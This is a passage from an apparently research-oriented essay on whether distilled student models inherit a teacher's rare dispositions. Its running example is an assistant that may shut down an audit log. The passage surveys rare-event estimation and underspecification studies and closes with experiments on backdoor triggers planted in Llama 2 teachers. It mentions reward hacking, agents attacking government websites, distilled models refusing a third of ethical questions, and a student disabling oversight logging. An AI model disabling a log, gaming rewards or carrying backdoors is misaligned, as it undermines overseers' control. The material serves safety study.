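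The sceptical part of Kripke's argument does not apply to the log, though. The sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the person meant, but there is a fact about what the teacher would do with a given request, at least if the request fits within the length of text it can read. The teacher's weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and the developers can find these probabilities by running the model. Their difficulty is simply that they never gave the request to the teacher or the student.

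### What learning theory guarantees

Under standard assumptions, agreement on a million prompts still supports a definite conclusion. Suppose the possible students form a finite class H, chosen before anyone draws the prompts, and that the n prompts are independent draws from the distillation distribution. For simplicity, suppose also that each model has one fixed answer per prompt, so that a student either agrees with the teacher on a prompt or doesn't.

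Take a student that disagrees with the teacher on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. The chance that it agrees on one random prompt is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees on all n is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such students. The chance that any of them gets through all n prompts is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

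ε = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every student in the class that matches the teacher on all n prompts disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. With ln|H| = 1,000, ln(1/δ) = 3 (about 95% confidence) and n = 1,000,000, ε is about 0.001, so on prompts like those in training, the student will differ from the teacher at most about once in a thousand.

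That is a strong result for everyday work, but it only bounds the student's total disagreement with the teacher over the whole distribution. The disagreement may be concentrated anywhere, so in a region with probability p, the student may disagree on up to a fraction ε/p of the region.

| Probability of the region | Expected training prompts in it | Disagreement the bound allows there |
|---|---|---|
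| 10% | 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

If a situation has a probability below about one in a thousand, the bound permits a student that never does what the teacher would do in it, partly because the bound has to cover so many students at once. If the developers had been worried about only one patched student, specified in advance, the term ln|H| would be zero and ε would be 3 in a million. A patch on a region of probability 0.01% would then almost certainly show up, since about a hundred of the prompts would trigger it. If the region had probability zero, no number of prompts would reveal the patch, even for a single student.

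The figure of 1,000 for ln|H| is also very generous. It assumes that about 1,440 bits are enough to specify a student. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so ln|H| is about 11 billion if the class contains every setting of the weights. The formula then gives an ε of about 11,000, which does not constrain a fraction that cannot exceed 1. More refined bounds replace the count with a measure of which students are likely, so they depend on the training procedure's inductive bias. Teney and colleagues note that learning requires such biases even for new inputs from the training distribution.

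If the class of possible students is small enough for the bound to be informative, a student that matches the teacher on a million random prompts very probably matches it on most other prompts of the same kind. This makes it very unlikely that the student copies the teacher on the sampled prompts and does something else everywhere else. A class that contained such a student for every possible sample would be too large for the bound to be useful. The bound still allows students that match the teacher in general but differ in some small or unsampled region.

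### Whether the patched student is contrived

A fair objection is that nobody would build a patched student and training would never find one. The patch needs a detector for requests that stop the log. Training changes weights to reduce the loss, and a detector that never fires on a training prompt does not reduce it, so nothing in training would create the detector. On this view, the patched student is only a logical possibility and has no bearing on real students.

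This objection seems right about the particular student Q, but Q was only meant to show that such students exist, and others behave the same way without a patch. Suppose that the teacher protects its log because of a rule it learned in its own training, and that this rule has no effect on how it summarises contracts or repairs spreadsheets. A student that learns to do ordinary work well but never acquires the rule matches the teacher on every training prompt. It will shut down the logging service because it treats logging as one more service that customers do not use. The complaint about detectors now counts against the developers, because nothing in the training would build a detector for threats to the log that leads the student to protect it.

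The student is more likely to match the teacher if the teacher's conduct is part of a general habit, such as asking before it does anything that is hard to undo. The teacher would then also ask in ordinary work, before it overwrites a spreadsheet or deletes a folder. A student that learned the habit from those cases might well extend it to the log, even with no log prompt in its training. But it might instead learn something narrower, such as asking before it destroys a user's files, which would fit the training answers equally well.

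Logic alone does not determine which of these students training will produce. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a procedure sensitive only to performance on the training distribution will return an arbitrary model from among the best performers. Training can still produce one kind of model much more often than others, provided the cause is something other than performance. How likely it is to produce the student that asks therefore depends on which of the students that match the teacher's answers it tends to produce. Finding out requires training students on ordinary work and then giving them the requests that were left out.

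## How rarity hides a disposition from training and from tests

If requests that endanger the log rarely appear among the training prompts, training does little to shape how the student handles them, and if they are also rare in tests, nobody finds out how it handles them. How serious this is depends partly on why such requests are rare.

### Three kinds of rarity

In the simplest case, the situation has a small but positive probability under the distillation distribution. Perhaps one request in ten million would stop the logging service. A large enough sample would contain some of these requests, so the obstacle is the time and compute needed to generate and run that many.

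A situation can also have zero probability of appearing among the prompts. Suppose the developers take their prompts from the records of an older assistant that had no permission to stop services, so nobody ever asked it to. Drawing a billion prompts instead of a million would still produce no such request. A successor is quite likely to meet situations missing from the records, since people tend to give a more capable model new tools and permissions.

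Finally, the situation may be common while the feature that makes it dangerous is rare. Staff may ask the assistant every day to free up memory, but the logging service is only rarely among the services it would stop. Developers who look through the prompt set will find thousands of memory requests and may well conclude that the set covers this situation.

Language models can fail in this way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one version, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In examples from two other models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors, though errors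 were much less concentrated on some problems. These are arithmetic errors rather than failures of values, but a tester would have had no obvious reason to single out 2/7.

Wording can also determine whether a rare behaviour appears. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then tried 25 rewordings that were not designed to trick the model. One, which asked for the "leading method" to encourage such views, raised the chance to 28%.

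### What a million prompts leave out

If a situation appears in a prompt with probability r and the developers draw n prompts independently, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn) when r is small. At a rate of one in ten million, a set of a million prompts has a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of containing no instance. The developers would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

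The same formula shows that a clean test record can't rule out rare failures. If the student passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate r that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million clean tests therefore allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero.

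The limit applies to the overall failure rate, which is how often the situation arises multiplied by how often the student fails in it. If one request in ten million endangers the log and the student mishandles every one, its overall failure rate is one in ten million, a thirtieth of the limit. A student with no disposition to protect the log could therefore pass a million tests without a failure, yet switch the log off about 100 times in a billion uses. Ruling this out would take about 30 million clean tests.

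Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists dependence between trials and drift over time as sources of uncertainty in assessing a language model. If the million tests were 10,000 different requests with a hundred near-copies of each, the limit could be closer to three in ten thousand. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave better in the tests.

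### How averaging dilutes the loss

Even when the prompts include a few instances, they have little influence on the average that training reduces. Suppose requests that endanger the log have probability one in a million, and on these the student differs from the teacher by 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms). That is a severe disagreement. It is what a single token would contribute if the teacher were certain of a word to which the student gave a probability of only 0.7%. Yet the addition to the average loss is

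0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005.

The Transformer-to-Mamba student described earlier fell short of its teacher by about 0.011 nats per token (the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities). This figure gives only a sense of scale, because the test measured how well each model predicted existing text rather than the student's KL divergence from the teacher. The gap is about 2,000 times as large as the contribution from the log, so a student could lower its loss as much by closing one two-thousandth of the gap as by removing the log's contribution entirely.

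| Probability of the situation | Expected instances in a million prompts | Chance of no instance | Average loss from a 5-nat difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% | 0.000005 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1 | 90% | 0.0000005 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

This calculation errs on the high side, because it assumes a difference of 5 nats at every token of the answer. In training on the teacher's text, the models might disagree only at the first token, where the teacher starts to ask a question and the student starts to comply. After that, the student is continuing the teacher's words and may predict them well. In an answer of 200 tokens, the average difference would then be 5/200 = 0.025 nats, which would add 0.000000025 to the overall loss. On-policy distillation may do better here, because it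 trains on the student's own answers, which could go wrong at many tokens.

Even when the student's average error is small, its error on a rare instance is large, so the training step that includes that instance changes the weights substantially in the right direction. But such an instance comes up only once in a million prompts, and the steps before and after it adjust the same weights to fit other prompts. A large student might still memorise the example, especially if training goes through the prompts several times, but it might learn only how to answer that one request.

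Because rare prompts are diluted among the others, training does very little to correct the student's behaviour on them unless the developers add more such prompts or give them more weight. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make the general point that training to minimise expected loss leaves models susceptible to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

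### Estimating rare behaviours from small samples

Developers who cannot run 30 million tests might try to estimate the rate of a failure from far fewer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in a very simple setting, giving tiny transformers of one, two and four layers random strings of tokens and estimating how often each model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

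The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the alteration. If an input produces the rare output and is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The method fails if no sampled input produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's internal activations into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs. This doesn't require finding an input that produces the rare output, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

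Parulekar and Liu found that this recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their own method, which works through a series of intermediate levels, was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because its errors tend to be overestimates. A developer worried about the log might reasonably prefer overestimates.

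Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a chance of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is more worrying than one with a chance of one in a million. They transformed the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

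Under this transformation, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. It would then be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could thus predict that fairly risky queries will turn up before seeing any.

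When Jones and colleagues forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The misuse queries were mostly requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across their tests of the highest elicitation probability, their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's weights elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions and predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice, with an average error of 0.05. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

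Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts cover larger numbers of the same kind of request. The forecasts also depend on near misses. A student that never learned to protect the log might become gradually more likely to stop a service without asking as the service more closely resembles a log, and the rule could detect that trend. The patched student would show no such trend before a request triggered its patch.

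Several methods from 2026 use similar ideas in more realistic settings. Angell and colleagues, for example, gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. They then altered each model's internal activations so that it misbehaved more often, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a student's developers have, but it only estimates the risk for requests that somebody has already written down.

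Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the requests instead. Their method learns which names and numbers cause errors and draws more problems with those values. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It separated two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on a problem, with estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the method has to find some failures before it can learn, and Kim and colleagues left out cases with too few failures.

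In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they find the prompts that give the longest answers, search among similar prompts for longer ones, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three steps and 40% of the last group reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004. They could make such estimates with as few as 200 runs. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

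Splitting an event into steps works for length because an answer can be somewhat too long, but it is harder to see what the steps would be for switching off a log. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosteriorBench* that most unwanted behaviours are all-or-nothing in this way. They tested methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, using a billion answers from a small model as the reference, and found none that produced faithful examples with little compute. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute but stopped helping much after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples eventually worked better, but it first required sampling enough answers to find them.

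Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons, their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true figure was 35.2.

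Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment, including its tools, and the real one. Such differences are a concern for an assistant whose dangerous acts are commands to a computer. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 300 in ten million, so a failure that occurs once in ten million is 300 times too rare to detect.

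These methods can make the rate of rare failures much easier to estimate, at least when developers know what to look for and can find a few examples or near misses. But each method estimates the rate under a particular distribution of inputs. If requests that endanger the log have probability zero under that distribution, the correct estimate for failures on those requests is zero, however the student would treat them.

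### Whether high stakes go with rarity

Premise 3 was that the situations in which the teacher's values matter most are rare or missing among the prompts. There are several reasons to expect this. Organisations try to make irreversible acts rare, for example by requiring approval before anyone deletes a backup. Few users can give an assistant access to a payment system or a power grid, so such requests are a small share of the total. Prompts taken from old records cannot include new circumstances. People also usually notice and fix failures that are both frequent and very damaging, so the very damaging failures that remain are mostly rare.

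Xun and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents tried to hack government websites while doing ordinary data retrieval. This is consistent with some rare feature of the situation having triggered the behaviour.

But some high-stakes situations are common. People ask chatbots about drug doses and chest pain every day, and programmers often ask for code that handles passwords. A serious mistake in any of these cases could ruin someone's life. A million ordinary prompts would include many such requests, so training would offer many chances to correct the student, and tests would be likely to expose its mistakes. The argument from rarity is weak in these cases and applies only to some high-stakes situations. Its premise is too strong if it means that most of them are rare.

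One way to compare the two groups is by expected harm, which is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and the average damage per failure. The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Cases in a billion uses | Damage per case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total in a spreadsheet | 1,000,000 | $10 | $10 million |
| Wrong drug dose | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Shutting down the log | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

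On these numbers, the log matters as much as the drug doses, even though it comes up a hundred times less often. But the developers would learn much less about it from a million tests. They would expect to see about 1,000 spreadsheet errors and ten wrong doses, enough for at least a rough estimate of each rate. They would most likely see no failures involving the log, and that result would be consistent with up to 3,000 such failures in a billion uses. The expected harm from those failures could therefore be anything from zero to $3 billion.

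If the prompts are representative of use, a situation that is rare in training is also rare in use, which limits the harm. The log matters in the table only because each case is so damaging. This limit no longer holds if the situation becomes more common after training. Wu and Hilton give this possibility as one reason to care about behaviour that never shows up in training. Adversaries are an obvious cause, since an employee who wants to hide something has a reason to look for a request that stops the log. If such requests rose from one in ten million to one in 10,000, the 100 cases in a billion would become 100,000.

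Their other reason is that some failures are so catastrophic that even one would be unacceptable, so the chance of any failure matters more than the average. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion uses, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 billion tests without a failure, so confidence at that level has to come from something other than counting successful tests.

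## Whether equally good students differ elsewhere in practice

Researchers can find out what kinds of students training tends to produce by repeating the same training many times and comparing the results. Most such experiments have used human labels rather than a teacher's outputs, but they are still relevant to distillation because in both cases the model is trained to reproduce given answers.

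### The same training with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues test a training procedure for underspecification by training several models that differ only in something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed that sets a network's initial weights. They then look for a stress test, meaning a set of specially chosen inputs, on which the models differ even though they score alike on ordinary held-out data. If all the models fail in the same way, the cause could be training data in which the wrong behaviour scores well, but differences between the models point to underspecification.

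In 2020, researchers trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Average accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between models. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Brightening the photographs had much less effect, with an average of 60.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered photographs.

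They also counted how often two of these models gave different answers to the same photograph. The rate was 24.5% on ordinary photographs and 50.9% on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Some of this increase would occur even without any deep difference between the models, because the models were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet, and two models that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

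D'Amour and colleagues also tested how language models treat gender, which comes closer to a question of values. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks by further training (fine-tuning). They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. These differences correlated with the actual share of women in each profession only weakly in some models (0.3) and quite strongly in others (0.7), so the training data evidently did not determine how much a model would rely on gender.

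An earlier experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out examples, pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence that reuses its words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on these pairs.

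| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Two people joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The models varied greatly on only some kinds of sentence. Given the passive sentence "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly all of them would wrongly conclude that the student stopped the doctor. Training therefore produced consistent behaviour on some sentences outside the ordinary test, even if consistently wrong in this case, while behaviour on others depended on the seed. Nobody could tell from the score of about 84% which behaviours depended on the seed.

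A small test set can exaggerate the differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between runs. Test-set noise cannot explain the standard deviation of 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found between models on swapped sentences. If every model had the same 19% chance of getting each sentence right, independently, even a test of 100 sentences would give a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

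According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that do fairly well on such sentences lie in a different basin from the models that fail. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The successful models use syntax, while the others mostly compare words. The same training can therefore produce quite different solutions, depending on the seed.

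Changing the seed produces only the models that ordinary training tends to find. Teney and colleagues looked for others by training several models together and penalising any two that were sensitive to the same small changes in an input. For questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the picture. They note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models. Experiments that vary only the seed therefore probably understate how many students fit the data. But ordinary distillation is less likely to produce a student that appears only under a special penalty.

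### Reward models that agree until it matters

Similar differences appear in the reward models used to train chatbots. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% when judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

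The researchers then had a language model write 16 answers to a prompt and used each reward model to pick the best. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed much more often than chance, and some of their disagreements may have been over answers of nearly equal quality. The scores are stronger evidence that the models differ. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answer significantly lower than the model that chose it did, while those from the same run gave scores closer to that model's own. This gap remained in larger models.

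Two models can be equally accurate without agreeing, though. If each is right on 70% of comparisons, they could disagree on as many as 60%. The reward models may have differed noticeably even on ordinary comparisons, so they resemble the two students in the log example less closely than McCoy and colleagues' models do.

The reward models disagreed more when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score highly with one of them. Such training steers the language model towards answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward models have had the least guidance on such answers. Reward model behaviour that hardly mattered on the original data can then affect every answer.

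Combining the scores of several reward models helped, but it did not remove the errors that all of them shared. In one case, every model gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Developers could try something similar with distillation by training several students and comparing their answers to requests outside the prompt set. This would expose behaviour that depends on the seed, but it would miss anything that all the students lack. If no training prompt concerns the log, they might all lack the disposition to protect it.

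### How closely students copy a teacher

A teacher's probabilities carry more information than labels, so distillation might narrow these differences. Stanton and colleagues measured how closely distilled students match their teachers. Their simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer.

Two accurate models will often agree even if neither has learned from the other. If a teacher is right on 95% of inputs and another model is right on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. If the other model is right on only 55%, they can agree on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also tested students of a different teacher, to see how much agreement came from accuracy alone.

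In their easiest case, they trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. This teacher was about 85% accurate. They then distilled it into a network of the same design, using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, so the student must have copied more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

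The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Distilling a ResNet-56 network into another of the same design gave less than 80% agreement on test photographs, even with 50,000 synthetic photographs added. With five ResNet-56 networks combined as the teacher, flipping and cropping the training photographs gave 84.5% agreement, and the best alternative, blending pairs of photographs, gave only 86%. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from student and teacher both classifying the photographs correctly.

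Stanton and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Fidelity was low even when the student had the same network design as the teacher, so the student was not too small. Fidelity was also low with another network design, on the larger ImageNet collection, and when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers distilled on photographs that the teacher had not trained on, the best agreement was still only about 85%.

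They mainly blamed optimisation, because students often failed to match the teacher even on the training images. With the 50,000 synthetic photographs, identical networks agreed on 95% of the distillation data. When the researchers combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement fell to 60%. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% with plain flips and crops after 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000.

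A perfect student existed in these cases, since a copy of the teacher's weights would always match the teacher. To see why training did not find one, the researchers started the student from a mixture of the teacher's trained weights and random weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Starting from the teacher's initial weights, the random ones it had before its own training, made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test photographs against 77.2% from other random weights. There are theoretical reasons to expect shared initial weights to help in some settings, but here the starting weights helped only when they included a good part of what the teacher had learned, which is hard to give to a successor with a new architecture.

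Optimisation doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. With only flips and crops, ResNet-56 students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the training photographs but agreed with it on about 84.5% of test photographs of the same kind. That looks like the identifiability problem, because matching the teacher on the training photographs didn't settle how the students would classify new ones. Stanton and colleagues argue that more varied images would have helped more if missing data were the main obstacle. But they also found that adding images makes optimisation harder, so a small improvement doesn't rule out missing data as a major problem. Combining rotations, flips and colour changes gave the lowest agreement in training but higher agreement on test photographs than some other methods.

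The log example assumes that the student matches the teacher perfectly on the sampled prompts, which real students may not do. If a student fails to match the teacher on ordinary work, developers have even less reason to expect a match on the log. Poor optimisation and missing prompts also need different remedies. Developers can see poor optimisation in the training loss and may be able to fix it with better starting weights or a better training method, but neither would supply the missing prompts. Adding prompts addresses that gap, though it may leave the student further from the teacher on the prompts it already had.

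In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) later found a closer link between fidelity and the benefits of distillation. They trained pairs of students on different fractions of the teacher's data, one student on the teacher's probabilities and the other on ordinary labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the student trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and the distilled student about 61%. With the full dataset, they reached 74% and 77%. Fidelity never reached 100%, but the more distillation raised it, the more accuracy tended to rise. They conclude that most of the benefit is associated with matching the teacher, and that the match need not be perfect.

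Lanzillotta and colleagues also found some evidence that distillation reduces variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, distilled students with different initial weights resembled one another internally much more than students trained on labels did. The spread that McCoy and colleagues found might therefore be smaller under distillation. It is unclear whether this extends to language models, where distilled students often resembled the teacher internally less than students trained without distillation did.

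### Language models that imitate stronger ones

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When the researchers instead trained on about 6,000 generated examples that resembled one factual test, accuracy on that test approached ChatGPT's.

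The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. When asked a technical question about machine learning, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the base models, which had learned far less in pretraining than ChatGPT. A more capable successor would not have this handicap, and stopping to ask a human takes little knowledge. The study still matters for value transfer because people who compared answers to ordinary prompts missed large differences that showed up in targeted tests.

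More recently, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured conduct as well as skill. It compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with matched instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary chat models. Developers had distilled the reasoning models from stronger ones.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
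| Toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity when instructions forbid it | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped replies under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped replies when instructions encourage bias without naming a group | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 49.7% |
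| Refusals to judge a short ethical scenario | 0.5% | 32.0% |

After distillation, toxicity stayed close to its earlier level, stereotyping at least doubled, and leaks of personal data fell sharply. The distilled models refused about a third of the ethical questions, which the instruction-tuned models almost always answered. An overall judgment of whether distillation preserved the model's values would hide these differences.

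Kini and colleagues also measured the KL divergence over whole answers between one small distilled model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. It was about 27 on the ethical questions and 357 on the toxicity prompts under neutral instructions. Yet refusals of ethical questions rose about sixtyfold on average across the distilled models, while toxicity rose only slightly. The researchers suggest treating large divergences as a warning sign, and the training method with the largest ones did produce some of the worst behaviour. But in the distilled models, the size of the divergence did not reliably indicate which behaviour would change. Longer answers may partly explain this, since divergence over a whole answer grows with its length.

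These figures compare the student with an instruction-tuned model rather than with its teacher, so they do not measure fidelity. The student may have copied the teacher well if the teacher also gives stereotyped replies about 10% of the time, but it has failed to copy the teacher if the teacher rarely gives them. Finding out would require running the same tests on the teacher.

These figures are also averages, mostly over prompts designed to bring out the behaviour. A student could match its teacher on all of them and still treat one unusual kind of request differently. The image and language experiments mostly measured accuracy. When a question has a correct answer, student and teacher can each reach it independently, as Stanton and colleagues' comparison with students of other teachers suggests. It is less obvious what would lead two models independently to the same habit of checking with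 a human before stopping a service, so agreement on values outside the training prompts could be lower than these experiments suggest.

To test this directly, researchers need to know what the teacher does in some situation, keep that situation out of the student's training prompts, and then see how the student responds to it. They can do this by making the teacher give a particular response only under a condition they choose.

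## What planted rare behaviours show about inheritance

A planted behaviour is a response that researchers train a teacher to give only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Researchers know both the trigger and the response, so they can search the distillation data for them. They seldom know the exact condition for a disposition that the teacher learned naturally, and can't easily check whether the student's training data contained hints of it.

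In the log example, the trigger corresponds to a request that would switch off the log, and the planted response to stopping to ask. If a student never saw the trigger in training but responds to it as the teacher does, it must have learned the behaviour from the teacher's other outputs. Researchers also need to measure how often the student gives the response without the trigger, because it may do so for unrelated reasons.

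Most of this work comes from computer security, where researchers call a planted behaviour a backdoor and worry that students will inherit it. The same experiments are also informative for developers who want students to inherit a trusted model's values.

### Students trained on ordinary instructions

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) began with six versions of Llama 2, an open model, each trained by other researchers to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The team distilled each version into the ordinary Llama 2 chat model by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the answers.

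| Trigger | Teacher, without trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, without trigger | Student, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One made-up word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Any one of several strings | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several strings together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| A phrase giving the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| A mention of one company | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
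| A codeword at the end | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

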